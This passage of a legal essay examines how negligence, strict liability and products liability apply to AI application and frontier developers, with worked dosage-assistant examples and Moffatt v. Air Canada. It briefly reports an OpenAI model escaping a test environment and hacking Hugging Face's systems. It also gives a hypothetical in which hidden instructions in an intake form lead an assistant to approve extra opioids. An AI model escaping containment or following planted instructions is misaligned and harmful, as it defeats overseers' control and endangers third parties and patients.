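# Tort Liability for AI Harms: Application Developers, Frontier Developers and the Limits of Negligence

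## The question a court must answer when an AI system causes harm

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever is legally responsible for the injury. A tort claim is separate from any criminal charge and does not require a contract between the two sides, so a pedestrian can sue a driver she has never met. In the United States, judges make most tort law case by case, and each state has its own version. Legislatures can change the rules by statute, for everyone or for a single industry.

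Tort law's general rules apply to a new technology before any legislature has dealt with it. Ramakrishnan builds his account of AI liability on this premise in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The United States has little advance regulation of the most powerful AI models, so tort law governs them by default. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. But there is no single federal standard for harmful uses of AI, and Och, in *Negligence & AI* (2026), expects courts to fill the gap differently across jurisdictions.

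Families have sued OpenAI and Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, over suicides that they blame on chatbot conversations. A federal court in Florida let one of these suits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go ahead in 2025, but by January 2026 Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle it along with four related cases. Most viable tort claims end in settlement, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out, and because settlements set no precedent, case law on general-purpose AI develops more slowly.

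A 2025 California statute bars defendants in suits over AI harms from arguing that the AI acted on its own. Courts there and elsewhere must still decide whether a company is liable only if it was careless, or even if it was not.

### What a negligence claim requires

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a small firm sells pharmacies an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about their prescriptions. The firm pays a large AI company for access to a language model instead of training its own. The assistant tells a patient to take double the right dose, and she spends a week in hospital. To win damages from the firm for negligence, she must prove duty, breach, causation and harm.

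A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards someone. It is seldom in doubt when a person has been physically injured. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that everyone has a general duty not to carelessly injure anyone foreseeably at risk or damage their property. The duty is much narrower when the plaintiff has only lost money or suffered distress, and judges also limit it for policy reasons. The Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of common-law rules, gives the example of car dealers. Some of their customers will foreseeably drive badly, but courts have ruled that a dealer has no duty to check whether a buyer has a valid licence.

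Breach is the failure to take the care the duty required. Courts weigh the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. A wrong dose can kill, patients are certain to ask about doses, and automatically checking each answer against the pharmacy's own records might be little burden. If the firm left that check out, a jury could well find a breach. Evidence that the rest of the industry uses such a check would greatly help the patient. Compliance with every regulation would help the firm, though courts usually treat it as necessary but not sufficient.

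A claim that looks easy can fail on causation. The patient must show that the firm's carelessness, not just the assistant's answer, led to the overdose. If the firm skipped its tests, but the tests would not have caught this error, the patient loses. The injury must also be of a kind that the firm could have foreseen. With AI, the causal link can be hard to trace. If a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

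Finally, the patient must have suffered actual harm. If a pharmacist had caught the wrong dose in time, the patient would have no negligence claim, however careless the firm had been. Damage to an election or to the quality of public information seldom counts as actual harm, because it is not an injury to particular people or their property.

### Paying without having been careless

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, whether or not they were careful. The plaintiff must still prove causation and harm, but not breach. American law confines strict liability to certain fields, two of which matter most for AI.

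One form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when done with care. The usual example is storing explosives in a town. If they blow up and damage the neighbours' houses, the owner must pay for the damage, even if the store had good locks and fire doors. Courts are slow to add activities to this category.

The other is products liability, the rules that make sellers pay for harm from defective products. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California ruled for a waitress who had cut her hand when a Coca-Cola bottle broke in it. The majority relied on negligence. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but argued that the maker should pay without any proof of carelessness, partly because an injured person cannot know the manufacturing process well enough to identify what went wrong. American courts took up his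 idea in the 1960s.

Products liability is only partly strict, however. The maker of a bottle with a flaw in the glass is liable even if its factory controls were excellent, but a claim that a whole product line is badly designed is often judged by something close to a reasonable-care standard. The balance between strict liability and reasonable care varies by state. State courts also haven't clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. This is why Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

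### What turns on the choice

A negligence plaintiff needs evidence of what the company did or failed to do. The patient in the pharmacy case has the assistant's answer on her phone, but the test records, safety reviews and internal messages are in the company's files. Her lawyers have to pay to get them and to have an expert explain them. Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury where a model has behaved outrageously. He worries that the expense and uncertainty lower the settlement a victim can get and may deter her from suing at all. Many tort scholars are more pessimistic, and Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* reports a common view among them that the opacity of AI ordinarily makes it infeasible to prove negligence or a defect. Much of this evidence would not matter under strict liability.

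The choice between negligence and strict liability also decides who bears the losses from accidents that reasonable care does not prevent. Suppose an assistant gives ten million answers a year, and thorough testing reduces dangerous answers to one in a million, which no reasonable precaution could improve on. Ten patients a year still get a dangerous answer. Under negligence, those who are harmed or their insurers bear the losses. Under strict liability, the firm pays and will try to recover the money through its prices. Supporters of strict liability think this spreads the cost more fairly, since the firm can insure against it. Geistfeld objects that this argument leaves out how much strict liability could add to the insurance costs of the people it is meant to protect.

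The liability rule also affects how firms behave. A firm that faces negligence liability has a financial reason to take the precautions a court would expect, but little reason to go beyond them. If it has to pay for every injury, it has reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of, and to ask whether it should offer the service at all. But a company that pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit may withhold a useful service, and much of Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability is based on this danger.

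### How an AI product reaches the person it injures

The pharmacy's assistant runs on a model from a frontier developer, a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The firm starts with a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and enormous computing power, generally from a cloud provider. Its engineers choose the structure that will turn inputs into outputs. The model is a huge array of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. A learning algorithm feeds the model part of a sentence, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this until the predictions are reliable.

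The result is a foundation model, trained on very broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Nobody wrote its weights by hand, so an expert witness in a lawsuit can't look for a faulty line of code, as they could in traditional software, where a programmer specified each step. People made decisions about the data, the training methods, the tests and the safeguards.

At this stage the model can only predict text. Fine-tuning, which is additional training on chosen examples, teaches it to follow instructions or answer legal questions, and can also discourage it from giving advice on making weapons. Developers add reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards good outputs. Some rewards reflect human preferences, and others come from solving problems with checkable answers. Training on such problems accounts for most of the recent gains in mathematics and programming.

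The developer must then decide how to let others use the model. Most frontier developers offer it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Outsiders never get access to the weights, and the developer can watch for suspicious use, check users' identities and suspend customers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. A person with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. But open release also lets outside researchers examine the model directly, when they could otherwise only send it queries. Structured access is a middle option that gives trusted users more access than the general public.

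An application developer is a firm that builds a product or service on an AI model that another company trained. The developer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's question. It may also connect the model to databases and other software, or fine-tune a copy for the job. The pharmacy is the deployer, the business that uses the application with its customers or staff, and the patient is the user.

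Any of these parties may be sued. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes guidance on new technology, considered a health service trust that relies on another company's AI diagnostic tool. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the trust could be liable if a fault in the tool injures a patient, even if the trust took all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from its developer.

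An AI model can cause harm without an application, a deployer or a customer. Frontier developers use and test their own models inside the firm, a practice known as internal deployment. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Thieves might also steal a model's weights before the developer has released anything. A liability rule that applies only once a product is sold will not cover such cases.

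### What each kind of developer controls, can test and can foresee

The frontier developer decides what data the model learns from, which behaviour the training rewards, which safeguards to include and who gets access. An application developer that works through an API has no control over the original weights, but it chooses the instructions, the tools, the customers and the marketing claims. It may also decide who reviews the output, such as whether a pharmacist sees a medical answer before the patient does. If the weights are open, the application developer can also change the model as it likes, and the frontier developer can neither monitor those copies nor correct a flaw in them that it discovers later.

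Testing is easier for a firm whose product has one job. The pharmacy software company can write a thousand questions about doses, run them through the assistant and have a pharmacist mark the answers. But it cannot easily learn why the model got one wrong, since research on a model's inner workings generally requires the weights. The frontier developer has the weights and far more expertise, but its model has no single job. Ramakrishnan adds that a little fine-tuning or additional software can raise a model's performance well above what its developer saw in testing, so some capabilities may be discovered only after release.

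Much the same is true of foresight. A company that sells to pharmacies can foresee a wrong dose, but nobody can list everything people might do with a model that writes software, discusses their health and operates a computer for them. Regulators face a version of this problem. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) says that many regulatory tools grew out of concerns about task-specific AI and carry assumptions from it.

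The contrast has limits, because the pharmacy's assistant is built on a general model and a patient can ask it about anything. The application developer therefore has to consider more than doses unless it blocks other topics. The frontier developer is also better placed to see some dangers. It tests whether its models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which a pharmacy software company has no reason to do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the AI companies' own public warnings tend to support the conclusion that such misuse is foreseeable.

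Some firms are both kinds of developer. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs ChatGPT, its own public application. When a family sues over a ChatGPT conversation, the same company trained the model, wrote its instructions and served the user, so it has no separate application developer to blame. A firm can also move from one role towards the other, as when an application developer heavily retrains an open-weight model and so takes over some of the decisions of the firm that first trained it. A court therefore has to look at which decisions the defendant made. The Institute for Law & AI similarly advises policymakers to identify the harm, and the actor best placed to prevent it, as precisely as they can.

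### The dispute over the rule

Ramakrishnan estimates that scholars who want to replace negligence for AI significantly outnumber those who defend it. He thinks many of them reached this view with narrower systems in mind, such as self-driving cars and medical devices. He would keep negligence as the foundation, because a general duty of care can apply wherever a general-purpose model causes harm, and would reform it where victims now have too little chance of compensation. The legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson want strict liability for the most dangerous AI.

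Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), doubt that a single rule should prevail. They start with the black-box problem, the inability to look inside an AI system and establish what it did and how, which has led some scholars to turn away from tort law altogether. Abraham and Sharkey reply that in many cases a court need not look inside. A jury in a negligence case measures the company's conduct against an objective standard of reasonableness, and a design-defect claim concerns the product. Even torts classed as intentional, such as invasion of privacy and defamation, can apply to AI where liability depends on the outcome rather than on anyone's state of mind. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, the court can ask how such a car ought to perform without examining how its software came to turn the car.

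This is a good answer to the claim that tort law cannot, in principle, handle AI harms, but it does less to reduce the cost of suing. A negligence plaintiff still has to show what a careful company would have done differently, and with a general-purpose model that may take expensive evidence about training and testing. The answer also does not help where the law requires proof of a state of mind. For example, a public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

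Abraham and Sharkey think a different problem is more serious, and say that others have overlooked it. Over several centuries, the common law moved from many special rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care. For example, courts used to set different standards for landowners' duties to customers, social guests and trespassers, until California adopted a general duty of reasonable care in 1968 and a number of other states followed. Abraham and Sharkey argue that the best approach for AI will go against this trend and use diverse rules.

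The joint article rejects three uniform solutions. Courts could treat all AI as a product and apply the rules on defective design and failure to warn. They could treat all of it as a service and apply negligence throughout. Or the law could grant immunity by analogy to Section 230, the federal provision that largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The article argues that each of these would be unworkable more often than not. It would instead match the rule to the application and the type of harm, using negligence for some, products liability or strict liability for others, and in places a scheme designed by a legislature. It gives products liability a smaller role than Sharkey did in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where she wrote that few approaches held as much promise.

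State and federal regulation bears on how courts assign liability, because it will interact with whatever rules they adopt. The availability of insurance should also inform how much liability it is reasonable to impose, since bearing losses that no insurer will cover affects a company differently from paying a predictable premium.

Abraham and Sharkey call it a critical question whether courts can apply several liability rules to what looks like one subject. Frontier developers make the question harder. An application tends to fall into one category, as a vehicle or a companion chatbot does. A foundation model can support many applications, so the firm that trained it could face negligence in one suit and products liability in the next, over the same weights. A chemical manufacturer already faces different rules for its storage tanks, its products and its delivery lorries, but those are separate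 activities with separate precautions, whereas a decision about how to train a model affects every application at the same time.

Others also sort AI harms into categories, with different results. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal compensation scheme, modelled on workers' compensation, under which businesses would pay for physical injuries regardless of fault. The scheme would replace state tort claims for the harms it covered. For financial and legal AI, Logue would rely on existing tort and fiduciary principles. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI deals with bodily injury and property damage and leaves defamation, privacy and copyright to separate work.

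A court can first ask whether the application developer was careless, because that case is the most familiar, and then ask the same about the frontier developer. If both contributed to the injury, the court must divide the loss between them. For strict liability, it must decide whether the AI system is a product and whether frontier development is abnormally dangerous. A legislature must consider how developers would respond to each rule and how to write the difference between the two kinds of developer into a statute. It must also decide what to do about harms for which no lawsuit is adequate, such as a catastrophe whose damages exceed everything the company owns.

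## Judging whether an application developer was negligent

Suppose a firm of ten people sells clinics an assistant for drafting dosage instructions. The firm pays a frontier developer for access to the model and has never trained one itself. A clinician enters the prescription, the assistant puts it into plain language, and the clinic sends the result to the patient. One draft gives the dose as 10 milligrams when the prescription was for 1. Nobody notices, and the patient suffers a permanent injury.

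Because the injury is physical, the firm is unlikely to succeed in denying that it owed her a duty of care. It will contest breach and causation, probably starting with the claim that nobody could have predicted the error. A language model can handle a thousand prescriptions correctly and get the next one wrong, and no one at the firm can explain why.

Some scholars think this unpredictability makes negligence a poor fit for AI. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, responds that the defendant only has to be able to foresee the category of harm, not the exact event. A firm whose product writes doses can foresee wrong doses. The firm is also unlikely to succeed by blaming the model as an independent cause. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, thinks a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible, even if the particular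 error was surprising.

The firm has a stronger argument that the harm was unforeseeable when someone else has interfered with the product. For example, a patient might hide instructions in an intake form so that the assistant approves extra opioid tablets. The firm may still be liable, because courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger. Choi sees a stronger defence where a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently, as might happen if a hospital adapted the assistant using its own records.

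### Weighing a precaution against the risk

Courts compare the burden of the precaution that the defendant left out with the harm it would have prevented, so a firm does not have to remove every danger it foresees. Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison in algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York harbour. The barges broke loose, and one, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, and the court had to decide whether the owner was careless to leave it unattended.

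Hand named three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is in breach if

B < P × L

Hand applied his formula without numbers. He reasoned that the danger was greater in a crowded harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges about in the short January days, so the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. But he also counted the burden on the attendant, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and that the attendant had to go ashore at times.

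Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice P has to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of injury. Suppose the ten-person firm could add an automatic check that compares every draft with the prescription, at a cost of 20,000 dollars a year. The check would cut the yearly chance of an injury worth 1.5 million dollars in damages from 4% to 1%. The expected loss would fall from 60,000 dollars a year to 15,000. Because this reduction of 45,000 dollars is more than the check costs, a firm that leaves it out to save money is in breach.

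Fairly small changes to the figures reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Yearly cost of the check (dollars) | Yearly chance of injury, without and with the check | Size of the injury (dollars) | Expected yearly saving (dollars) | Is it a breach to omit the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 4%, 1% | 1,500,000 | 45,000 | Yes |
| The check costs more | 50,000 | 4%, 1% | 1,500,000 | 45,000 | No |
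| The check misses most errors | 20,000 | 4%, 3% | 1,500,000 | 15,000 | No |
| The injury is milder | 20,000 | 4%, 1% | 500,000 | 15,000 | No |
| The firm has a quarter as many clinics | 20,000 | 1%, 0.25% | 1,500,000 | 11,250 | No |

The last row matters most to a young firm. The check costs about the same to build and run for ten clinics as for forty, but the chance of an injury grows with the number of patients. If the original figures describe a firm with forty clinics, the check becomes worth its cost at about eighteen clinics. A growing firm may therefore be careless to omit the check in its third year, even if omitting it was reasonable in its first.

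The burden includes the time spent clearing false alarms as well as the price of the software. Herbosch distinguishes false alarms from missed errors and points out that too many false alarms can make a tool impractical. Suppose the clinics produce 30,000 drafts a year, the check wrongly stops 2% of them, and a clinician needs five minutes to clear each stopped draft. At 100 dollars an hour, that adds 5,000 dollars a year, and the check is still well worth having. If it wrongly stops 20% of the drafts, it adds 50,000 dollars a year, and the total burden exceeds the saving.

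The plaintiff's lawyer chooses which missing precaution to complain about, so it also matters which precautions the firm already had. She might argue that the firm should have paid a pharmacist 50,000 dollars a year to read every draft, which would have reduced the chance of injury to 0.5%. Compared with doing nothing, this reduces the expected harm by 52,500 dollars, which is more than the pharmacist costs, so it seems to be required. But if the firm already has the automatic check, the pharmacist reduces the chance of injury only from 1% to 0.5%, which lowers the expected harm by 7,500 dollars. That is far less than the pharmacist costs, so the firm is not negligent for stopping at the automatic check.

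No jury will see figures this tidy, but a firm that counts the errors its clinics catch can estimate how often one will get through, and past awards for similar injuries give some idea of the loss. The formula also has no variable for the defendant's size. 20,000 dollars is a lot of money to a firm of ten people, but the formula compares it only with the injuries it would prevent. Inexperience is no excuse either. Choi explains that the standard is objective, so an unpaid hobbyist has to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeller would know, though neither has to adopt cutting-edge research.

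### Precautions a court could examine

Most precautions such a firm can take are ordinary software practice. Testing is the obvious one, and the firm has to repeat it because the frontier developer may replace the model with a newer version. The firm could keep a few hundred prescriptions with known correct instructions and test the model on them after every update. This would show, for example, whether the new version misplaces decimal points more often than the old one.

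It is harder to say how much testing is enough. Herbosch notes that there is no single measure of accuracy and that at some point further improvement costs more than it is worth. In medicine, a missed error usually matters more than a false alarm, so an assistant can score well on overall accuracy and still make the mistakes that injure people. Herbosch also argues that outperforming humans is not enough on its own, because expectations rise as AI improves. A firm whose assistant makes half as many mistakes as the average nurse may still have left out a check that would have prevented most of the remaining ones. But a firm is not negligent just because a competitor's product scores higher.

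The firm can also limit what the assistant can do. An AI agent is a system that acts with little or no human oversight. An agent that can write a draft but cannot send it or alter the prescription record has fewer ways to injure anyone. A programmer can also write a fixed rule that blocks any dose above the maximum in a standard drug reference, whatever the model produces. Such rules are cheap and easy to test, and a jury can understand them without an expert on neural networks.

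Human review is another option. Herbosch thinks it is especially important where an error could cause serious economic, moral or medical harm, and adds that a system is easier to supervise if it shows the basis for its output. The dosage assistant, for example, might display the original prescription next to the draft. A reviewer who has to approve 300 drafts a day with nothing to compare them against will catch few errors, and a court could reasonably find that the firm had designed the review step poorly.

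Logs let the firm find a pattern of errors before a second accident, although they don't prevent the first. A useful log records the prescription, the model version, the draft and who approved it. Herbosch treats accurate logs as part of how a developer shows diligence, especially for systems that continue to learn or receive updates.

Finally, the firm should warn clinics that the assistant makes mistakes and explain how to use it safely. This costs almost nothing, so the firm has little excuse for leaving it out. But if busy clinicians ignore the warning and the chance of injury stays near 4%, the automatic check is still worth its price, and the warning does not excuse the firm from adding it.

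In England, the customer has similar duties. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consulted on a draft statement on AI harms until February 2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary, the Taskforce thinks professionals are likely to breach their duty if they use an AI system for client work without proper due diligence or fail to oversee its outputs. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the Taskforce's position as largely unchanged in the final version. Customers with these duties have reason to ask a supplier for its test results before they sign, and an injured person's lawyer can later ask for the same documents.

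### What comparable firms do, and what statutes require

The ten-person firm may reply that none of its competitors has an automatic check. Hand dealt with this argument in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio forecasts had predicted worsening weather, and other tows had taken shelter, but the two tugs had no working radio receivers. Only one company on that coast supplied receivers to its tugs. The rest relied on their crews, some of whom brought their own.

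Hand still held the tugs liable. In a passage that lawyers still quote, and that Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reprints for economics students, he accepted that reasonable precautions are usually the common ones. But he added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Some precautions are so important that a defendant cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everyone else does too. If custom were a defence, an industry could set its own legal standard by agreeing to take very few precautions.

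Other firms' practices are still evidence. If most suppliers of medical assistants compare drafts with prescriptions, the jury learns that the check is practicable and affordable. If none does, the firm can argue that the check is harder than it looks. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand also said that custom might control whether a barge needed an attendant at night, though he did not decide the point.

The facts of the tug case resemble a young software market more than its famous sentence suggests. Hand found no custom at all about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. Receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable. He wrote that a court could then simply say that the careful owners were right and the others too slack. Suppliers of AI applications are likely to differ in their precautions in the same way for some years, and a plaintiff can point to the careful ones.

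Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating certain safety statutes, including many traffic laws, itself proves a lack of reasonable care. If a state required a pharmacist to approve all machine-written dosage instructions, and the firm designed its product to skip that step, the patient would not need the Hand formula to prove breach.

Official standards could also help a jury judge negligence if they were precise enough. Choi is not impressed by the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It lists broad principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. A jury would learn little about a dosage assistant from hearing that its maker followed such a framework.

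### Whether the lapse caused the injury

Even after proving breach, the patient must show that the missing check would probably have prevented her injury. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand considered causation separately for the barge's collision and its sinking. The attendant's absence did not cause the collision, because the men from the tug would have ignored any protest he made about the mooring lines. But if he had been aboard, he would have found the leak and called for help, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore recovered in full for the collision damage but bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

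Similarly, an automatic check that compares the draft with the prescription would catch a tenfold dosing error but not a dangerous interaction between two drugs the doctor prescribed together. A patient harmed by the interaction therefore cannot base a negligence claim on the developer's failure to include that check.

A patient can also fail to prove causation if the check would have prevented only a minority of injuries. She must show on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not, that the check would have prevented hers. In the original example, it prevents three injuries out of four, so it would probably have prevented hers. If it instead reduced the yearly chance of injury only from 4% to 2.5%, the expected saving would be 22,500 dollars. That is still more than the check costs, so leaving it out would still be a breach. But the check would have prevented only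 37.5% of the injuries. Without other evidence, each victim would lose, although the firm was careless towards all of them.

The patient may have better evidence than an average. If the firm kept the prescription and the faulty draft, an expert can run the check on them and see whether it raises an alarm. She can then prove her case without explaining why the model wrote the wrong number, which would be much harder. If the firm kept nothing, the outcome depends on how the court treats missing evidence. HSF Kramer reports the Taskforce's view that English courts may adapt by making assumptions about what lost evidence would have shown.

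### The airline chatbot case

The clearest ruling so far on an ordinary business's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within days and got no refund. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used misleading words.

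Moffatt claimed 880 Canadian dollars. The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because they were in a commercial relationship as service provider and consumer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another.

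Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision gives little guidance on breach. Rivers did not say which precaution the airline had left out, what it would have cost or how often the chatbot made mistakes. Air Canada had given him no information about how the chatbot worked. He inferred carelessness from a false statement and the lack of a good explanation for it. In practice this is close to strict liability, although a company that brought its test records to the hearing might have done better. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it is not clear whether the chatbot used AI.

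The case also concerned a deployer. The decision does not mention an outside supplier, so it does not settle what a firm that built such a chatbot would owe the passenger. HSF Kramer reports the Taskforce's view that, under English law, the maker of a bespoke chatbot is much more exposed to a claim over false statements than the developer of a general-purpose model who does not know about the particular use. A court is also more likely to attribute a chatbot's statements to a company that presents it as an authorised representative.

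Other courts have had few chances to develop these points. The barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court, announcing the final version of the Taskforce's statement in July 2026, still described AI harm as an area in which few cases had reached the courts (*The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). In the United States, the *Garcia* suit could have produced a full judgment on a chatbot company's care, but it settled.

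### Whether software has a standard of care

The analysis so far assumes that a court can tell careful software work from careless, which Choi thinks is often doubtful. People have tried for decades to define reasonable software development without agreeing, and there is little evidence that any one approach is clearly safer. He is somewhat more hopeful about AI, because the developer community is fairly small and most commercial systems use similar methods.

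His objection is serious when the complaint is about general quality. A jury would struggle to decide whether the firm should have written a better system prompt or tested 5,000 prescriptions instead of 500. The objection is weaker when the patient can name one missing precaution. She can argue that a product that copies doses should compare the copy with the original, without needing a theory of good programming.

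*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) considers treating AI developers as professionals, like doctors and lawyers. The law holds professionals to a different standard, customary care, under which the jury may ask only whether the defendant departed from accepted practice in the field. A doctor who follows a respectable minority school of medicine is not negligent for doing so. Choi would reserve this standard for occupations where the work depends on judgement because the field is not a precise science, even competent work carries a high risk of bad outcomes, and society needs the service.

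He does not think AI work meets the third condition yet. He prefers strict liability for now because society would lose less from a shortage of AI services than from a shortage of doctors. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would have courts move to customary care where experts disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they agree.

Choi's account of AI work weakens the case for treating application developers as professionals. He finds that most of the discretion lies in choosing the learning algorithm, setting its initial values and preparing the data. A firm that buys access to a finished model makes few of those choices. However, he argued in an earlier article that conventional software developers should count as professionals, and much of a dosage assistant is conventional software around a model.

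A stronger reason for caution about customary care is that the owners of the tugs might well have won under that standard, since only one company on the coast supplied radios. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Choi's article for Jotwell, expects a similar result for AI. Her example is OpenAI, which could argue that it already does more to prevent harm than most comparable companies, and so more than custom requires. She also observes that courts need not apply one standard to everything a professional does. A pharmacist who accidentally fills a prescription wrongly faces the ordinary test of reasonable care, and the dosage assistant's mistake is similar.

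Crootof agrees with Choi about strict liability in the near term, and the worked example shows the appeal of their position. Even with the check in place, patients bear an expected loss of $15,000 a year. Strict liability would shift that loss to the firm, and for an insured firm it would be a modest extra expense.

The case for strict liability is weaker when developers do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. Choi concedes in his essay on negligence that strict liability then works only as a penalty and produces no useful knowledge about safety. He also reports that courts have generally moved away from strict liability towards rules based on reasonableness. A plaintiff who sues an application developer today will therefore probably have to prove carelessness, whichever rule is better.

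### Waivers and lost money

The firm's contract with the clinic will probably limit its liability, and that limit may decide the whole of any dispute between them. The UK Taskforce expects contracts to govern most commercial disputes over AI, so cases that depend on negligence alone may be rare. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy. The decision therefore does not show whether a well-drafted clause would have protected it.

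A patient who never agreed to the firm's terms can sue the firm for her injury regardless of what the clinic signed, although the firm may then try to recover the money from the clinic. If she used the assistant directly and clicked to accept its terms, the firm has a stronger defence. Choi notes that some courts reduce or remove the duty of care towards people who voluntarily accept a risk. But a patient who does not know how often an assistant gets doses wrong has hardly made an informed decision to accept that risk.

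The economic-loss rule is a bigger obstacle to many claims. Courts often dismiss negligence claims for pure economic loss, which means lost money without injury to the plaintiff's body or property. The injured patient can recover her medical bills and lost wages because they follow from a physical injury. But if the firm sells a billing assistant that enters the wrong codes and costs a clinic $300,000 in rejected insurance claims, the clinic will probably have to rely on its contract, even if the firm was just as careless.

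Choi gives the usual reasons for the rule. Financial losses can spread from one business to the next without a clear limit, they are harder to measure, and the parties could have allocated the risk between themselves. The last reason is persuasive for a clinic that negotiated with its supplier, but much less so for a laboratory that never dealt with the supplier and loses work because the clinic could not pay its bills.

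A minority of American courts allow recovery for purely financial loss where they can limit the class of victims, and data-breach cases have become a notable exception to the usual rule against it. In England, the claimant needs a special relationship in which the defendant assumed responsibility. The customer in Moffatt lost only money, but recovered it because the airline had made a misleading statement and the customer reasonably relied on it. Developers of applications that give advice are therefore more exposed to such claims than developers of applications that work in the background.

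The rule also does not apply to professional malpractice. If courts treated AI developers as professionals, developers would be held to a more lenient standard of care but could face claims for financial loss that ordinary negligence excludes, so a company that asks for professional status might end up worse off.

### Where negligence works for small firms, and where it fails

Negligence law suits the dosage assistant because the same kind of mistake occurs across many clinics, so the firm can count near misses and a court can estimate the risk from real data. The main precautions are familiar and cost far less than the injuries they prevent. An insurer can also cover losses of this size. It would expect to pay out 60,000 dollars a year without the check and 15,000 with it, so it has good reason to insist on the check.

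Without insurance, the incentive can disappear. Suppose the firm has assets of 300,000 dollars. It cannot pay more than that, whatever a jury awards, so the check saves it only 3% of 300,000 dollars, or 9,000 dollars a year. Its owners would be better off skipping the 20,000-dollar check, although a court would call this a breach. Clinics could correct the problem by refusing to buy from uninsured suppliers, or a state could require insurance.

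Negligence also works badly for small injuries. Moffatt had no lawyer, and the tribunal's fees were 125 dollars. A patient who misses two days' work because of a slightly wrong dose may have lost 500 dollars, and no lawyer will hire a software expert for that. If the same thing happens to 200 patients a year, they lose 100,000 dollars between them, and unless they can sue together, the firm may never pay any of it. The firm will then leave those injuries out when it calculates what a precaution is worth.

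Sometimes the firm will have tested each update, compared every draft with the prescription and kept a clinician in charge, but a fault in the underlying model will have produced an error that none of these measures could reasonably have caught. The firm has then done everything a court could ask, so the patient has no negligence claim against it, and her lawyer will have to consider a claim against the company that trained the model.

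## Judging whether a frontier developer was negligent

A plaintiff who sues the company that trained the model has to prove the same four elements of duty, breach, causation and harm. Each is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because people use it for purposes its developer never intended, including crime. The leading test cases all concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI both trained and offered to the public.

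### The suits against OpenAI

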